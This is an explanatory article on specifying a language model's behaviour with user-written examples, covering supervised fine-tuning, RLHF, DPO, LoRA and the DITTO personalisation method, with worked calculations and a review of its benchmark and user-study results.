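# Demonstrated feedback: specifying a language model's behaviour with examples of the output users want

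## What is demonstrated feedback, and how does a model learn from it?

Demonstrated feedback is a way of specifying a language model's behaviour with examples of the output a person wants. A language model is a program that produces text one small piece at a time. Developers first train it on a very large body of text, then adjust its behaviour with human feedback, most often a person's choice between two of the model's outputs. In demonstrated feedback, the person supplies the output herself. Developers can then train the model further on her examples or place them in the prompt, which is called few-shot prompting. *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback* (Shaikh, Lam and colleagues, 2024) uses the term for DITTO, a method that adapts a model to one person from fewer than ten examples. Training on demonstrations is older and far more common than DITTO, and it is the usual first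 step in turning a raw language model into an assistant.

### One email, five ways of asking

Suppose Maya needs a colleague, Tom, to move Thursday's budget review. She asks a model for the email and gets four paragraphs, which open with a hope that the message finds Tom well and reach the request in the last line. What she would have sent is this:

> Can we move Thursday's budget review to Monday at 10? I won't have the Q3 numbers before then.

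That text is a demonstration, which is an output that a person wrote, edited or chose as an example of what the model should produce for a given prompt. Maya could have expressed the same wish in other ways.

| Form | What it is | What Maya gives |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | An example of the wanted output | The two sentences above |
| Comparison | A judgment that one of two outputs for the same prompt is better | "The second draft is better than the first" |
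| Rating | A score for a single output | 3 out of 7 |
| Critique | A written comment on what is wrong with an output or how to improve it | "Too long, and the request comes last" |
| Instruction | A description of the wanted output, usually given in advance | "Two sentences, request first, no pleasantries" |

The terms for different kinds of feedback are not settled. For instance, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) classes even a bare good-or-bad verdict as "critique", though most people would call it a rating. Metz, Lindner and colleagues observe in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) that comparisons have become so common that researchers often treat "human feedback" and "human preferences" as the same thing.

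Each form of feedback leaves something unspecified. The developer can learn from a 3 out of 7 that something is wrong with the draft, but not what. The critique and the instruction identify specific faults, but only those that Maya notices and can put into words. Her own email also includes choices she would probably never think to list, such as using a contraction, omitting the greeting and putting the reason after the request. But one example is not enough to determine which of these choices she cares about, or whether she would also skip the greeting when writing to a client. Much of the difficulty with demonstrations comes from this ambiguity.

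### Whose examples, and where they come from

According to Shaikh and colleagues, a user can provide demonstrations by writing examples from scratch, editing the model's drafts, or handing over past work. Writing from scratch takes the most effort but best shows how the person writes unaided. Editing takes less, but the finished text keeps whatever the user left unchanged, including phrases she would never have written. Past work takes no extra effort to produce, but it often comes without prompts. Maya's sent folder contains her emails but not the requests a model would have received for them, so someone has to reconstruct those requests before training on the pairs.

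An edited draft can provide both a demonstration and a correction. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) defines a demonstration as a standalone sample of the best behaviour, and a correction as a change that improves a particular flawed output. If Maya cuts the model's four paragraphs down to two sentences, a developer can use the two sentences by themselves as a demonstration. The developer can also keep the original draft and record a comparison in which the edited version is preferred. Researchers call the change itself a user edit.

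A more important difference is whether the person is demonstrating her own taste or somebody else's policy. The demonstrations behind most assistants come from hired annotators. For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, screened them with a test and gave them detailed written instructions (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). The contractors had to guess what each prompt's writer wanted, and Ouyang and colleagues warn that they could guess wrong. Maya is demonstrating her own taste, so dropping the greeting shows the model what she wants, even though it would be a mistake for a contractor whose guidelines required one.

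Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, makes the same objection to pooled feedback of every kind. If 60% of annotators like direct answers and 40% like careful caveats, a model trained on the average will be direct with everyone, and the 40% will repeatedly get answers that don't suit them. This is a position paper and the figures are a thought experiment, but the argument applies wherever users' tastes differ. It is weaker where one standard suits everyone, such as whether the email names the right day, and Gârbacea would also keep safety constraints common to all users.

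### Raising the probability of an example

To see what training does with Maya's email, it helps to treat a language model as a probability distribution over text. The model splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a prompt x and the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole output y is the product of these steps, as Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF Deciphered*, set out:

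π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × π(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

Here π stands for the model, which researchers also call the policy. It assigns some probability to every possible email to Tom. The probability is comparatively high for the four-paragraph version and low for Maya's.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is further training that raises the probability of the demonstrations. Its loss, the number that training tries to make small, is the average of the negative log-probabilities of the demonstration's tokens:

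Loss(SFT) = −(1/n) × Σₜ log π(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

A token with probability 1 adds nothing to this loss, and an improbable token adds a lot. Take just the first three tokens of Maya's email, "Can we move", with invented but plausible probabilities (the logarithms are natural ones):

| Token | Probability before | −log before | Probability after | −log after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can | 0.02 | 3.91 | 0.20 | 1.61 |
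| we | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| move | 0.10 | 2.30 | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| All three | 0.001 (product) | 2.30 (average) | 0.064 (product) | 0.92 (average) |

The loss falls from 2.30 to 0.92, and the opening becomes 64 times as likely. More than half of the original loss came from the token "Can", because nearly all of the model's emails begin with a greeting. At each step, training pushes a token's score up by an amount equal to one minus the token's current probability, so the push is 0.98 for "Can" and only 0.50 for "we". The places where Maya departs most from what the model usually writes therefore get most of the correction, without anyone marking them.

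SFT has no way to mark an output as bad. The probabilities of all possible first tokens sum to one, so the extra 0.18 for "Can" has to come from other openings, but the loss is the same whichever openings lose it. The formula does not specifically penalise "I hope this finds you well". Chaudhari and colleagues show this by writing out the update rules. The SFT update uses only positive samples, while reinforcement learning scores outputs the model produces itself and uses both good and bad ones. They add that pure copying tends to fail on prompts unlike those in the examples, since the model never gets feedback on anything the demonstrator did not write. This is a clear risk with only a handful of emails, because a model trained on them enough times will memorise them and the loss will approach zero.

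### Rewards, comparisons and the reference model

The alternative to copying is to ask what makes one output better than another. A reward, r(x, y), is a number for how good output y is as a response to prompt x. Maya can't write down her reward function for emails; hardly anyone could. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) estimates one from comparisons, and for this it needs a rule that links rewards to choices. The usual rule is the Bradley–Terry model. It states that the probability of a person preferring y⁺ to y⁻ depends only on the gap between their rewards:

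P(y⁺ preferred to y⁻) = σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Equal rewards mean a coin toss. A gap of 1 means that the person picks the better output about 73% of the time. Developers train a second network, the reward model, to give the numbers that best fit the recorded choices. They then have the language model generate outputs, score these with the reward model, and adjust the language model so that outputs with high scores become more likely. The goal of that last stage is to maximise

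E[ r(x, y) ] − β × E[ log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) ]

where E is the average over prompts and the model's own outputs, and π_ref is the reference model, that is, the model before this stage of training. The second term is a penalty for leaving the reference model behind, and β sets how heavy it is. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for it. The reward model is accurate only on text resembling what it saw in its own training, so a language model that wanders far enough away can collect high scores for nonsense. The penalty also keeps the outputs varied, where the reward alone would favour one top-scoring answer repeated for ever.

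The best possible solution to this objective is the reference model with each output's probability multiplied by exp(r/β) and then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. With a smaller β, the same difference in reward changes the probabilities more. Suppose only two emails existed, the reference model gave the long one a probability of 0.9 and Maya's 0.1, and Maya's had a reward higher by 1. With β = 5, the probability of her email rises to 12%. With β = 0.5 it reaches 45%, and with β = 0.05 the long email has less than one chance in fifty million.

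RLHF in this form is laborious. It involves several models at once and requires fresh outputs throughout training. Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, gets rid of the separate reward model by running the solution backwards. If the best model follows from the reward, then the reward follows from the best model:

r(x, y) = β log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + β log Z(x)

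Z(x) is the rescaling factor, a sum over every possible output, which makes it far too expensive to compute. But it depends only on the prompt. The Bradley–Terry rule subtracts the rewards of two outputs for the same prompt, so Z(x) appears twice with opposite signs and vanishes. That leaves a loss that contains only the language model and its reference:

Loss(DPO) = −log σ( β log[ π(y⁺ | x) / π_ref(y⁺ | x) ] − β log[ π(y⁻ | x) / π_ref(y⁻ | x) ] )

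The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) likens the result to supervised learning. The comparison is fair in practice, because training minimises a loss over a fixed set of pairs. The penalty for straying from the reference model remains, but as *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) points out, it is now part of the loss, through π_ref.

DPO needs pairs, and Maya has supplied only winners. The obvious move is to let the model supply the losers: her email becomes y⁺ and the model's four-paragraph draft becomes y⁻. Before training, π and π_ref are identical, so both logarithms are zero, the two terms cancel and the loss is −log σ(0) = 0.693. Now suppose that training raises the log-probability of Maya's email by 10 and lowers that of the draft by 10, both relative to the reference model, with β = 0.05. The margin inside σ is then

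0.05 × (10 − (−10)) = 1

and the loss falls to −log σ(1) = 0.313. A change of 10 in log-probability sounds violent, since it makes the email some 22,000 times as likely. Spread over the 25 or so tokens of her two sentences, it means that each token became about half again as likely, which is a moderate adjustment.

Rafailov and colleagues show that a pair's weight in the update shrinks as the model learns to order the pair correctly. Leaving aside the constant β, the weight in this example is 0.5 at the start and 0.27 once the margin reaches 1. When they removed the weighting, the model could degenerate.

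However, the comparison loss depends only on the difference between the two changes in log-probability. If Maya's email loses 5 while the draft loses 25, the margin is again 0.05 × 20 = 1 and the loss is again 0.313, yet the model is now less likely to write her email than before training. SFT's loss on her email can fall only if the email becomes more likely, but it has no term for the draft. The two losses complement each other, so it is natural to run SFT first and a comparison method afterwards, as DITTO does.

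This method assumes that the demonstration is better than whatever the developer pairs it with. Maya never compared the two texts; the developer inferred that she preferred hers because she wrote it. That inference is safe when the other draft is bloated, but if the draft is as good as hers, it puts a false comparison into the data. *RLHF-Blender* (2023), which describes an interface for collecting several kinds of feedback, offers the options of copying demonstrations directly through supervised learning or assigning them the highest possible reward. In their 2025 experiments, Metz and colleagues took the second approach and trained reward models to score demonstrations above random behaviour, which worked better than using other imperfect attempts for the comparison. Their demonstrators were trained software agents in simulated walking, driving and robot-arm tasks, so the finding is weak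 evidence about emails, where the random equivalent would be gibberish and would teach a model nothing about Maya's preferences.

### A small set of weights for each person

Both losses tell a developer how to change a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. A large model has billions of them, and a separate full copy for every user would be absurd. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, offered a way round this that has become a standard tool. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, freezes the original weights and learns a small correction beside them. If W is one of the model's weight matrices, with d rows and k columns, the adapted model uses

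W + BA

where B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and k columns, and r is tiny. Only A and B change during training. For GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model of 2020, d and k can both be 12,288, so that W holds about 151 million numbers. With r = 4, A and B together hold 98,304. B starts as all zeros, which means that the adapted model is at first identical to the original and moves away from it only as the examples require.

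Hu and colleagues applied the correction to only two kinds of matrix in each layer of GPT-3 and cut the file for one adapted version from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. A hundred adapted versions then take about 354 gigabytes, mostly for the shared original, compared with 35 terabytes for a hundred full copies. The system switches from Maya to the next user by subtracting her BA and adding the next user's. However, once the correction is merged into W, it is hard to serve different users in the same batch.

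In their tests, LoRA matched or beat the quality of full fine-tuning on GPT-3 and three smaller models. The tests covered language understanding, summarisation and database queries, but not imitation of one person's prose. Still, LoRA works with any training objective, including SFT and DPO, and Gârbacea lists it among the practical ways to adapt a model to individual users.

### Origins

The idea of showing a machine what to do is much older than language models. David Canfield Smith, whose 1975 thesis described a system named Pygmalion, is best known in this field for programming by demonstration, in which a user carries out a task and the computer generalises from the example. *Watch What I Do* (Cypher, Halbert and colleagues, 1993) collected the field's work. In *Eager*, a chapter of that book, Cypher describes having to paste a weekly meeting into each Monday of a calendar by hand, a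 chore that a computer should do but that most users cannot program. In another chapter, *Demonstrational Interfaces*, Myers widened the category to all systems that work from examples, whether or not anyone would call the result a program. This would include a model that learns from Maya's sent folder. These researchers also met the problem of the missing greeting. McDaniel, writing about the same technique, concedes that examples alone are vague and has the user add hints, such as selecting the important data at key moments.

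The other ideas came from robotics and machine learning. Imitation learning trains an agent to act as a demonstrator acted. The simplest version is behaviour cloning, which Chaudhari and colleagues trace to work by Pomerleau in 1988 and identify with what language-model researchers now call supervised fine-tuning. Inverse reinforcement learning, which Ng and colleagues developed in 2000 and Abbeel and Ng extended in 2004, infers the reward that the demonstrator seems to pursue and then trains on that reward. DITTO draws on both programming by demonstration and imitation learning. Behaviour cloning would treat Maya's email as a text to reproduce, while inverse reinforcement learning would use it to infer what she wanted. Her two short sentences leave that uncertain, since she may like brevity or may have been in a hurry.

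## Can a handful of examples from one person be enough?

Shaikh and colleagues built DITTO (Demonstration Iterated Task Optimization) to teach a model a person's style from fewer than ten texts. According to them, existing training methods can require roughly a thousand examples, and few people would write that many emails to train a model. At the 2025 ICLR machine-learning conference, they reported that a small model trained with DITTO imitated individual writers better than SFT did, and better than GPT-4 did with the same texts in its prompt. The advantage over SFT is moderate and appears in both of their evaluations, but the advantage over prompting has largely disappeared with stronger models.

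### How seven emails become thousands of pairs

Suppose Maya provides seven emails, each paired with the request a model would have received for it. DITTO begins with a short run of SFT on these pairs, which Shaikh and colleagues stop when the loss falls to about 1.00. At that loss, the model gives the tokens of her emails a probability of about 37% (as a geometric mean). With much more training, the model's drafts would be near-copies of her emails, and it would learn very little from comparing the two. A frozen copy of the model from the end of the SFT run becomes the reference model for all later steps.

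The working copy now writes ten drafts for each of the seven prompts. DITTO treats Maya's own email as better than all ten, without anyone reading them, and updates the model with ten steps of DPO. The updated model then writes seventy new drafts and the cycle repeats, for four rounds in all. From the second round on, DITTO also assumes that later drafts are better than earlier ones. The result is a complete ranking, with Maya's emails at the top, the newest drafts below them and the oldest at the bottom. Each training batch mixes three kinds of pair from this ranking:

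| Pair | Winner | Loser | Share of batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online | Demonstration | Draft from the current round | 70% |
| Replay | Demonstration | Draft from an earlier round | 20% |
| Between rounds | Draft from a later round | Draft from an earlier round | 10% |

Four rounds produce 7 × 10 × 4 = 280 drafts, so there are 280 possible pairs of a demonstration and a draft. Drafts from different rounds can also be paired. There are six combinations of a later round with an earlier one, and for each of the seven prompts, any of the ten later drafts can be paired with any of the ten earlier ones, which makes 6 × 7 × 10 × 10 = 4,200 possible pairs.

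Training uses only part of this large dataset. Forty steps with about 24 pairs each come to 960 pairs, and fewer than a hundred of those compare model outputs from different rounds. In the others, the winner is always one of Maya's seven emails, so each email wins about 120 times against a changing set of losers. DITTO therefore gathers plenty of evidence about what the model should stop writing, but its evidence about Maya is still limited to seven emails.

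The replay pairs are meant to prevent relapses. If the first drafts open with "I hope this finds you well" and the third-round drafts no longer do, the online pairs stop containing that opening, and without replay pairs nothing in the data would keep it from coming back. The pairs between rounds are included because there are so few demonstrations. Without them, training would lower the probability of every text except the seven demonstrations, which encourages memorisation. With them, a third-round draft that has dropped the greeting but still leaves the request to the last line is ranked above a first-round draft with both faults, so training also favours partial improvements.

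Shaikh and colleagues also derive the procedure from inverse reinforcement learning. They start with two linked problems. The first is to find the reward that best explains the ranking, and the second is to find the model that maximises that reward while staying close to the reference model. The second problem has an exact solution, which DPO also uses. Substituting it into the first gives the DPO loss, except that DITTO's pairs depend on the model being trained, which keeps generating new losing outputs, whereas ordinary DPO takes its pairs from a fixed dataset.

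### The benchmark: twenty writers and a GPT-4 judge

To test DITTO on many writers, Shaikh and colleagues used two collections built for authorship attribution, or working out who wrote a document. CMCC contains students' emails and short essays on controversial subjects, such as Denver's decision to legalise small amounts of marijuana. CCAT contains news articles by journalists. From each collection, they took ten authors and twelve texts per author. They used seven of each author's texts for training and the rest for tuning and testing. They used LoRA to train Mistral 7B, an open model with about seven billion parameters.

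GPT-4 then compared the methods' outputs two at a time, picking the one closer to a real text by the author. Shaikh and colleagues ran each comparison in both orders, since a model's choice can depend on which output comes first.

| Method | CMCC (students) | CCAT (journalists) |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, zero-shot (no examples in the prompt) | 27.3% | 18.1% |
| GPT-4, zero-shot | 31.9% | 19.4% |
| Mistral, few-shot | 46.9% | 40.4% |
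| GPT-4, few-shot | 63.9% | 53.7% |
| SPIN (self-play, designed for large datasets) | 51.6% | 62.1% |
| SFT | 56.8% | 73.9% |
| DITTO | 71.7% | 82.5% |

Each win rate is an average over all six opponents, so the seven figures in a column average 50%. DITTO's 71.7% includes easy wins over zero-shot prompting, so it doesn't show how often DITTO beats SFT alone. DITTO's average win rate across the two collections is 12 points higher than SFT's, 18 points higher than few-shot GPT-4's and 33 points higher than few-shot Mistral's. One passage of the paper gives the two few-shot margins as 27 and 37 points, but the paper's table does not support those figures.

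SFT's results also varied more from person to person than the averages show. On CMCC, its win rate ranged from 18% for one student to 86% for another, while DITTO's stayed between 58% and 82%. Much of DITTO's lead over SFT there comes from the students for whom SFT did poorly. DITTO had the best score for five of the ten students, tying with SFT on one. Few-shot prompting was best for four, and DITTO's average lead over few-shot GPT-4 on CMCC was not statistically significant. On CCAT, DITTO was best for nine of the ten journalists.

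These results depend on GPT-4's ability to recognise a person's style. Shaikh and colleagues tested this with 950 pairs of real texts on the same topic, one by the right student and one by another, and GPT-4 chose correctly 81.8% of the time. Random errors like these would shrink the gaps between methods, but a consistent bias would be more serious. The best-known bias is that language models favour text like their own, which would have helped the GPT-4 baselines and hurt DITTO. That bias also seems to have been weak here, since GPT-4 picked a student's real text over its own zero-shot output 98.8% of the time.

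Subject matter is another possible explanation for the CCAT scores. *Catch Me If You Can?* (2025), which tests how well newer models imitate a writer from five samples, also uses this collection. Authorship classifiers did consistently well on the collection, probably because its journalists cover distinct topics. A model trained on seven articles about Japanese banks can pick up banking vocabulary along with the journalist's habits, and a judge may reward both. This would help explain why both SFT and DITTO did better on the journalists than on the students.

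### The user study: sixteen people and their own emails

The people whose writing was in the benchmark never saw the models' imitations of it, so Shaikh and colleagues recruited 16 people on Twitter to judge imitations of their own writing. Each participant chose four email-writing tasks, such as asking an adviser for feedback. They wrote four demonstrations, two for each of two tasks, and the other two tasks served as the test.

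Participants could start from a GPT-4 draft or ignore it, and their finished texts differed a great deal from the drafts, with an average edit distance of 0.43 (0 would mean an unchanged draft). One participant wanted an email to a friend about a film. GPT-4 wrote a tidy recommendation of *Inception*, and the participant replaced it with a breathless complaint that *Tenet* still made no sense after three viewings.

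For the test, participants chose between two outputs at a time without knowing which method had produced them. Besides SFT and DITTO on Mistral, there were three ways of prompting GPT-4: zero-shot, few-shot with the participant's demonstrations, and a prompt that the participant had written and refined. Five methods form ten pairs, so two test tasks gave 20 choices per person and 320 in all. Each method took part in 128 of them, and the reported percentages correspond to these counts:

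| Method | Wins out of 128 | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| DITTO | 88 | 68.8% |
| SFT | 71 | 55.5% |
| GPT-4, few-shot | 66 | 51.6% |
| GPT-4, participant's own prompt | 60 | 46.9% |
| GPT-4, zero-shot | 35 | 27.3% |

Shaikh and colleagues found that DITTO's lead over every other method was statistically significant, but the sample is small. DITTO's result is based on 32 emails, two per participant, each used in four comparisons. Even if all 128 comparisons were independent, the 95% range would be about 61% to 77% for DITTO and 47% to 64% for SFT. The comparisons are not independent, because the same person judged the same email several times. It is safe to conclude that DITTO beats zero-shot prompting, but the size of its lead over SFT is much less certain.

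Many participants were PhD students who had experience with prompting, so their own prompts were probably better than most people's, which makes DITTO's win over them more impressive. But if they read a lot of AI-generated email, they may also be unusually tired of it. Shaikh and colleagues found that few-shot GPT-4 used words such as "appreciate", "greatly", "understanding" and "message" more often than DITTO did. Readers who mind such language less might rate GPT-4 higher. The study tested only emails, so it doesn't show how DITTO does with a report or a poem.

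DITTO's results are usually summarized as a single average. The survey *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) cites an improvement of 19%, a figure from the original abstract that means percentage points. That figure averages comparisons with both strong and weak methods. Anyone who has a few demonstrations and can train a model would otherwise use SFT, and DITTO's gain over SFT was about 12 points on the benchmark and 13 in the user study.

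### Which steps matter

Shaikh and colleagues reran DITTO on CMCC with one part changed at a time, a test known as ablation.

| Version | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Full DITTO | 70.1% |
| Without pairs between rounds | 68.1% |
| Without replay pairs | 63.6% |
| All drafts written at the start | 57.3% |
| Reference model updated every round | 45.8% |

The 4,200 possible pairs between rounds matter least. Removing them lowers the score by 2 points, which is about the standard error of DITTO's CMCC score in the main benchmark (2.3), so they may contribute nothing. Fresh drafts matter far more. The score falls by almost 13 points when all the drafts come from the first round, and training then keeps correcting faults that the model may no longer have.

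The largest drop in performance came from updating the reference model, and Shaikh and colleagues attribute this drop to overfitting. The DPO loss suggests how this could happen. If the current model becomes the new reference, all the log-ratios return to zero and every pair regains the weight it had at the start. Training then pushes just as hard towards the same seven texts in every round, and the penalty for moving away from the reference no longer counts how far the model has already moved from the original one.

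More rounds helped, though not steadily. The win rate was 31.5% higher, in relative terms, after four rounds than after one, but the second round was slightly worse than the first, and performance fell beyond six rounds. *TPMM-DPO* (2026) reports a similar pattern with a newer model, Llama 3.2 3B, which did best in the second round of repeated DPO and got worse in the third. The method assumes that each round improves on the last, so after a bad round the pairs between rounds would teach the model to prefer the worse drafts. These pairs make up only 10% of each batch, which limits the harm, but they contributed so little in the ablation that leaving them out looks reasonable.

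Using ten drafts per prompt instead of two raised the win rate by 21% in relative terms and made the results more even across authors, but using more than ten added little. Shaikh and colleagues also found that replacing DPO with other preference algorithms changed little. *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization* (2026) reports the same for Amazon reviews, where four variants, including IPO and KTO, brought no consistent gain.

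But the starting model matters a great deal. Shaikh and colleagues also tried few-shot prompting and SFT on the base version of Mistral, which has had no training in following instructions, and these won only 9.4% and 10.4% of their comparisons with DITTO. A few emails can adjust the style of a model that already follows instructions, but they are too few to teach a base model to follow them.

### How many demonstrations, and at what cost

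Many users will provide fewer than seven demonstrations, so Shaikh and colleagues also trained DITTO on smaller sets. Compared with a single demonstration, two raised the win rate by 5%, three by 11.9% and seven by 15.4%. The second and third demonstrations together therefore added more than three times as much as the next four. These figures leave out whatever the first demonstration contributed.

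The curve may flatten partly because the texts were alike. A student's essays on controversial subjects share a genre and a reader, so the third may well show most of what the seventh would. But Maya writes to colleagues, clients and her sister. Even if the model learned well from three emails to Tom, they would not show it how she addresses the other two kinds of reader.

DITTO took 15 minutes to train on seven demonstrations, while SFT took 2 minutes. The slowest step was generating the drafts. That is a short wait for one person, but a company that trained a model for each of a million users would need about 250,000 hours on a data-centre graphics processor with DITTO, compared with 33,000 with SFT.

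A more serious problem is that the models lose other abilities. DITTO's models often refused to write programs, with replies such as "I have no idea how to write code." Shaikh and colleagues measured this loss by testing one CMCC author's model on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. The original Mistral solved 31% at the first attempt, but only 13% after DITTO.

A result from ordinary model training suggests one reason. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes using DPO to teach a model to refuse unsafe requests. When the preferred text was a refusal written by a person and the rejected text was the model's own answer, the model began to refuse too often and lost other abilities. Neither problem appeared when the preferred text was a refusal that the model itself had produced. The developers blamed the low probability that the model gave to the human-written refusals, which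 meant that training had to change the model a lot. Personal demonstrations are also improbable under the model, which is why they are useful. DITTO's initial SFT should reduce the change needed, but evidently does not eliminate it.

Shaikh and colleagues' remedy relies on LoRA, which keeps the personal weights separate from the rest. Before each task, they show the original model the demonstrations and ask it whether to use the specialised model or the general one. If it chooses the general one, the system leaves out the personal weights. With this switch, the score on HumanEval returned to 31%, so the original model must have recognised the programming problems reliably.

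This test was easy because a coding exercise looks nothing like a student's essay. If Maya asks for an email to Tom that includes a spreadsheet formula, the task needs both her style and the general ability, but the switch can provide only one. The personal model is also still as bad at programming as it was before the switch was added.

### Is the demonstration always the better text?

DITTO never checks whether Maya's email is better than the draft beside it. Shaikh and colleagues justify the assumption by treating the demonstrator as an expert in her own preferences. If she writes what earns the highest reward on average, then no model can have a higher average:

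E[ r(x, y) ] for y from the demonstrator ≥ E[ r(x, y) ] for y from any model

The DITTO paper acknowledges that this inequality concerns averages, while DPO trains on individual pairs. A tired person sometimes writes a bad email, and the model sometimes writes a good one. Pairs in which the model's email is better should be rare early in training but become more common as its drafts improve, making DITTO's labels less reliable.

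A later experiment suggests how often the labels are wrong. In *Tuning-Free Personalized Alignment via Trial-Error-Explain In-Context Learning*, Cho, Sharma and colleagues (2025) reran DITTO on writers from the same two collections and had GPT-4o compare its outputs with what the writers had written for the same prompts. The writers' texts won 75% of the time on CMCC and 90% on CCAT. On this evidence, at least three in four labels are right about style, even after training. These figures don't measure whether the text is any good, and they come from writers who worked without help. If Maya made a demonstration by changing two words in a draft, the comparison would be much closer to a tie.

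Two other methods offer ways to reduce the risk. Cho and colleagues place the model's failed drafts in a prompt instead of training on them. They first ask the model whether each draft is already comparable to the user's text, and don't use it as a bad example if it is. *Personalized LLM Decoding via Contrasting Personal Preference* (2025) describes a training method close to DITTO, with the user's text as the winner and samples from the original model as candidates for the loser. It uses an estimate of the user's reward to find candidates the user would be unlikely to write. Either idea would fit into DITTO, but both depend on a model's judgment of what the user would write, which is what the demonstrations are supposed to teach.

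Correctly labelled pairs can also teach a model the wrong thing. In nine out of ten DITTO pairs, a person wrote the winner and a model wrote the loser. The model being trained could do well on these pairs by learning to sound less like a chatbot, without learning anything particular to Maya. *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization* includes a relevant test on Amazon book reviews, in which the loser was either another user's review or one generated by a model. Training with other users' reviews as losers gave outputs that shared more words with the target user's writing, scoring 0.360 on ROUGE-1 compared with 0.332 for model-generated losers. The difference is small and word overlap is a crude measure of style, but we would expect this result if machine-written losers mostly teach a model to avoid machine-like prose.

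A direct check would be to have the model write for Maya with weights trained on another person's examples. If readers could not tell the difference, DITTO would have learned a general human style rather than hers. *Unlocking Latent Personalization in LLMs* (2026) uses a similar control for a different method, giving the model the settings it had learned for a different user.

### What stronger models change

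Shaikh and colleagues tested DITTO on one model, Mistral 7B, and compared it with the 2023 version of GPT-4. Cho and colleagues repeated the comparison with two models from 2024, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet. They again used DITTO to train Mistral, and gave the two newer models the same demonstrations in a prompt. The percentages below show how often each prompted model beat DITTO in direct comparisons, so anything above 50% is a win for prompting.

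| Method | CMCC | CCAT |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, zero-shot | 9.0% | 21.0% |
| GPT-4o, few-shot | 42.5% | 76.5% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, zero-shot | 12.0% | 54.0% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, few-shot | 74.0% | 86.5% |

Few-shot prompting beat DITTO in three of the four comparisons, each time by a wide margin. The CCAT results are less reliable, because Claude beat DITTO there without seeing any examples, and Cho and colleagues suspect that some of the news articles were in Claude's training data. On the other dataset, CMCC, DITTO narrowly beat few-shot GPT-4o but lost clearly to few-shot Claude.

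The judge in this experiment was GPT-4o. It followed a more careful procedure than before, seeing five texts by the author instead of one and explaining its choice. Cho and colleagues kept only the ten authors in each collection whom it recognised most reliably, which raised its accuracy to about 97%. This selection makes the verdicts more dependable, but it also favours authors with a consistent style, who may be easier to imitate from a prompt. Cho also co-wrote the DITTO paper, so hostility to the method is unlikely to explain the result.

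The experiment cannot separate the effect of the method from that of the model, because DITTO ran on a small model, Mistral, and prompting ran on two much larger ones. DITTO was far ahead of few-shot prompting on Mistral in the original benchmark, and these results do not show that it would lose to prompting if both were used on Claude. The distinction may not matter to a user, since the strongest models are often available only through a provider's interface, where she can supply examples but cannot change the weights. DITTO makes more sense for someone who needs a small model that runs on her own hardware, perhaps because her emails are private. Cho and colleagues found that their prompting method did poorly on Mistral 7B, which kept imitating the drafts labelled as bad in the prompt.

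Whether a handful of examples is enough also depends on how the output is judged. In the same experiment, GPT-4o judged few-shot Claude's text more faithful than the student's real text in 43.5% of comparisons on CMCC, where guessing would give 50%. *Theory-Grounded Evaluation Exposes the Authorship Gap in LLM Personalization* (2026) reports much weaker results. It tested a newer model, Qwen 3 32B, with five posts from each of 50 bloggers, and measured the outputs with authorship analysis software. Only 31% of the few-shot outputs passed as the work of the same author. On one measure, the outputs of every prompting method resembled the blogger's writing less than a different person's posts would.

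The two experiments used different models and writers, which could explain the gap between their results. The gap could also come from how they measured style. A language-model judge detects an informal tone or a favourite phrase, while authorship software also counts details that few readers notice, such as how often a writer uses function words like "of" and "but". Maya would probably be content with an email that sounds right to her and to Tom. Matching her use of function words may take far more text than she has. *Weightless Fine-Tuning* (2026) cites experiments by Chakrabarty and colleagues in which human readers often accepted a model's imitation of an author's style, but that model had trained on everything the author had written.

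## Can examples steer a model without retraining it?

Maya can paste her seven emails above a new request and ask the model for an eighth. This is few-shot prompting, which needs no training run or access to the weights, and with strong models it has mostly overtaken DITTO. Two other methods also leave the original model unchanged. One turns her emails into a written description of her preferences, and the other uses them to compute a small adjustment that the system adds to the frozen model.

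### What a model does with the examples

SFT changes the model π. Few-shot prompting keeps π the same and changes the text that it continues. If Maya's requests and emails are (x₁, y₁) to (x₇, y₇), the model writes its answer to a new request x from

π(y | x₁, y₁, …, x₇, y₇, x)

instead of π(y | x). After seven emails without a greeting, an eighth without one becomes much more probable. Researchers call this in-context learning. It lasts only as long as the examples stay in the prompt, so without them the next email to Tom is likely to be four paragraphs again.

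A model can use examples by just copying from them. It might open every email with "Can we move", or write to a client that the Q3 numbers aren't ready. To be useful on a new request, it has to identify what the example emails have in common and apply that to different content. Copying and generalising are hard to tell apart from the output, since a short email that begins "Can we" could come from either.

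Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026), in *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, tested models on a puzzle where copying helps little. Sixteen fruits sit on a hidden four-by-four grid. The model is given a random walk across the grid, written as a list of 48 to 80 fruits, each next to the one before it on the grid. A few pairs, such as lime and fig, then show what it means to move two steps to the right, and the model must make the same move from another fruit. Earlier work had found that models fail at this. Matsutani and colleagues placed complete solved puzzles before the question, each with the fruits rearranged, so knowing the positions in one puzzle did not help with the next. Accuracy rose in nine models from seven families, and it also rose when the solved puzzles used a grid of a different shape.

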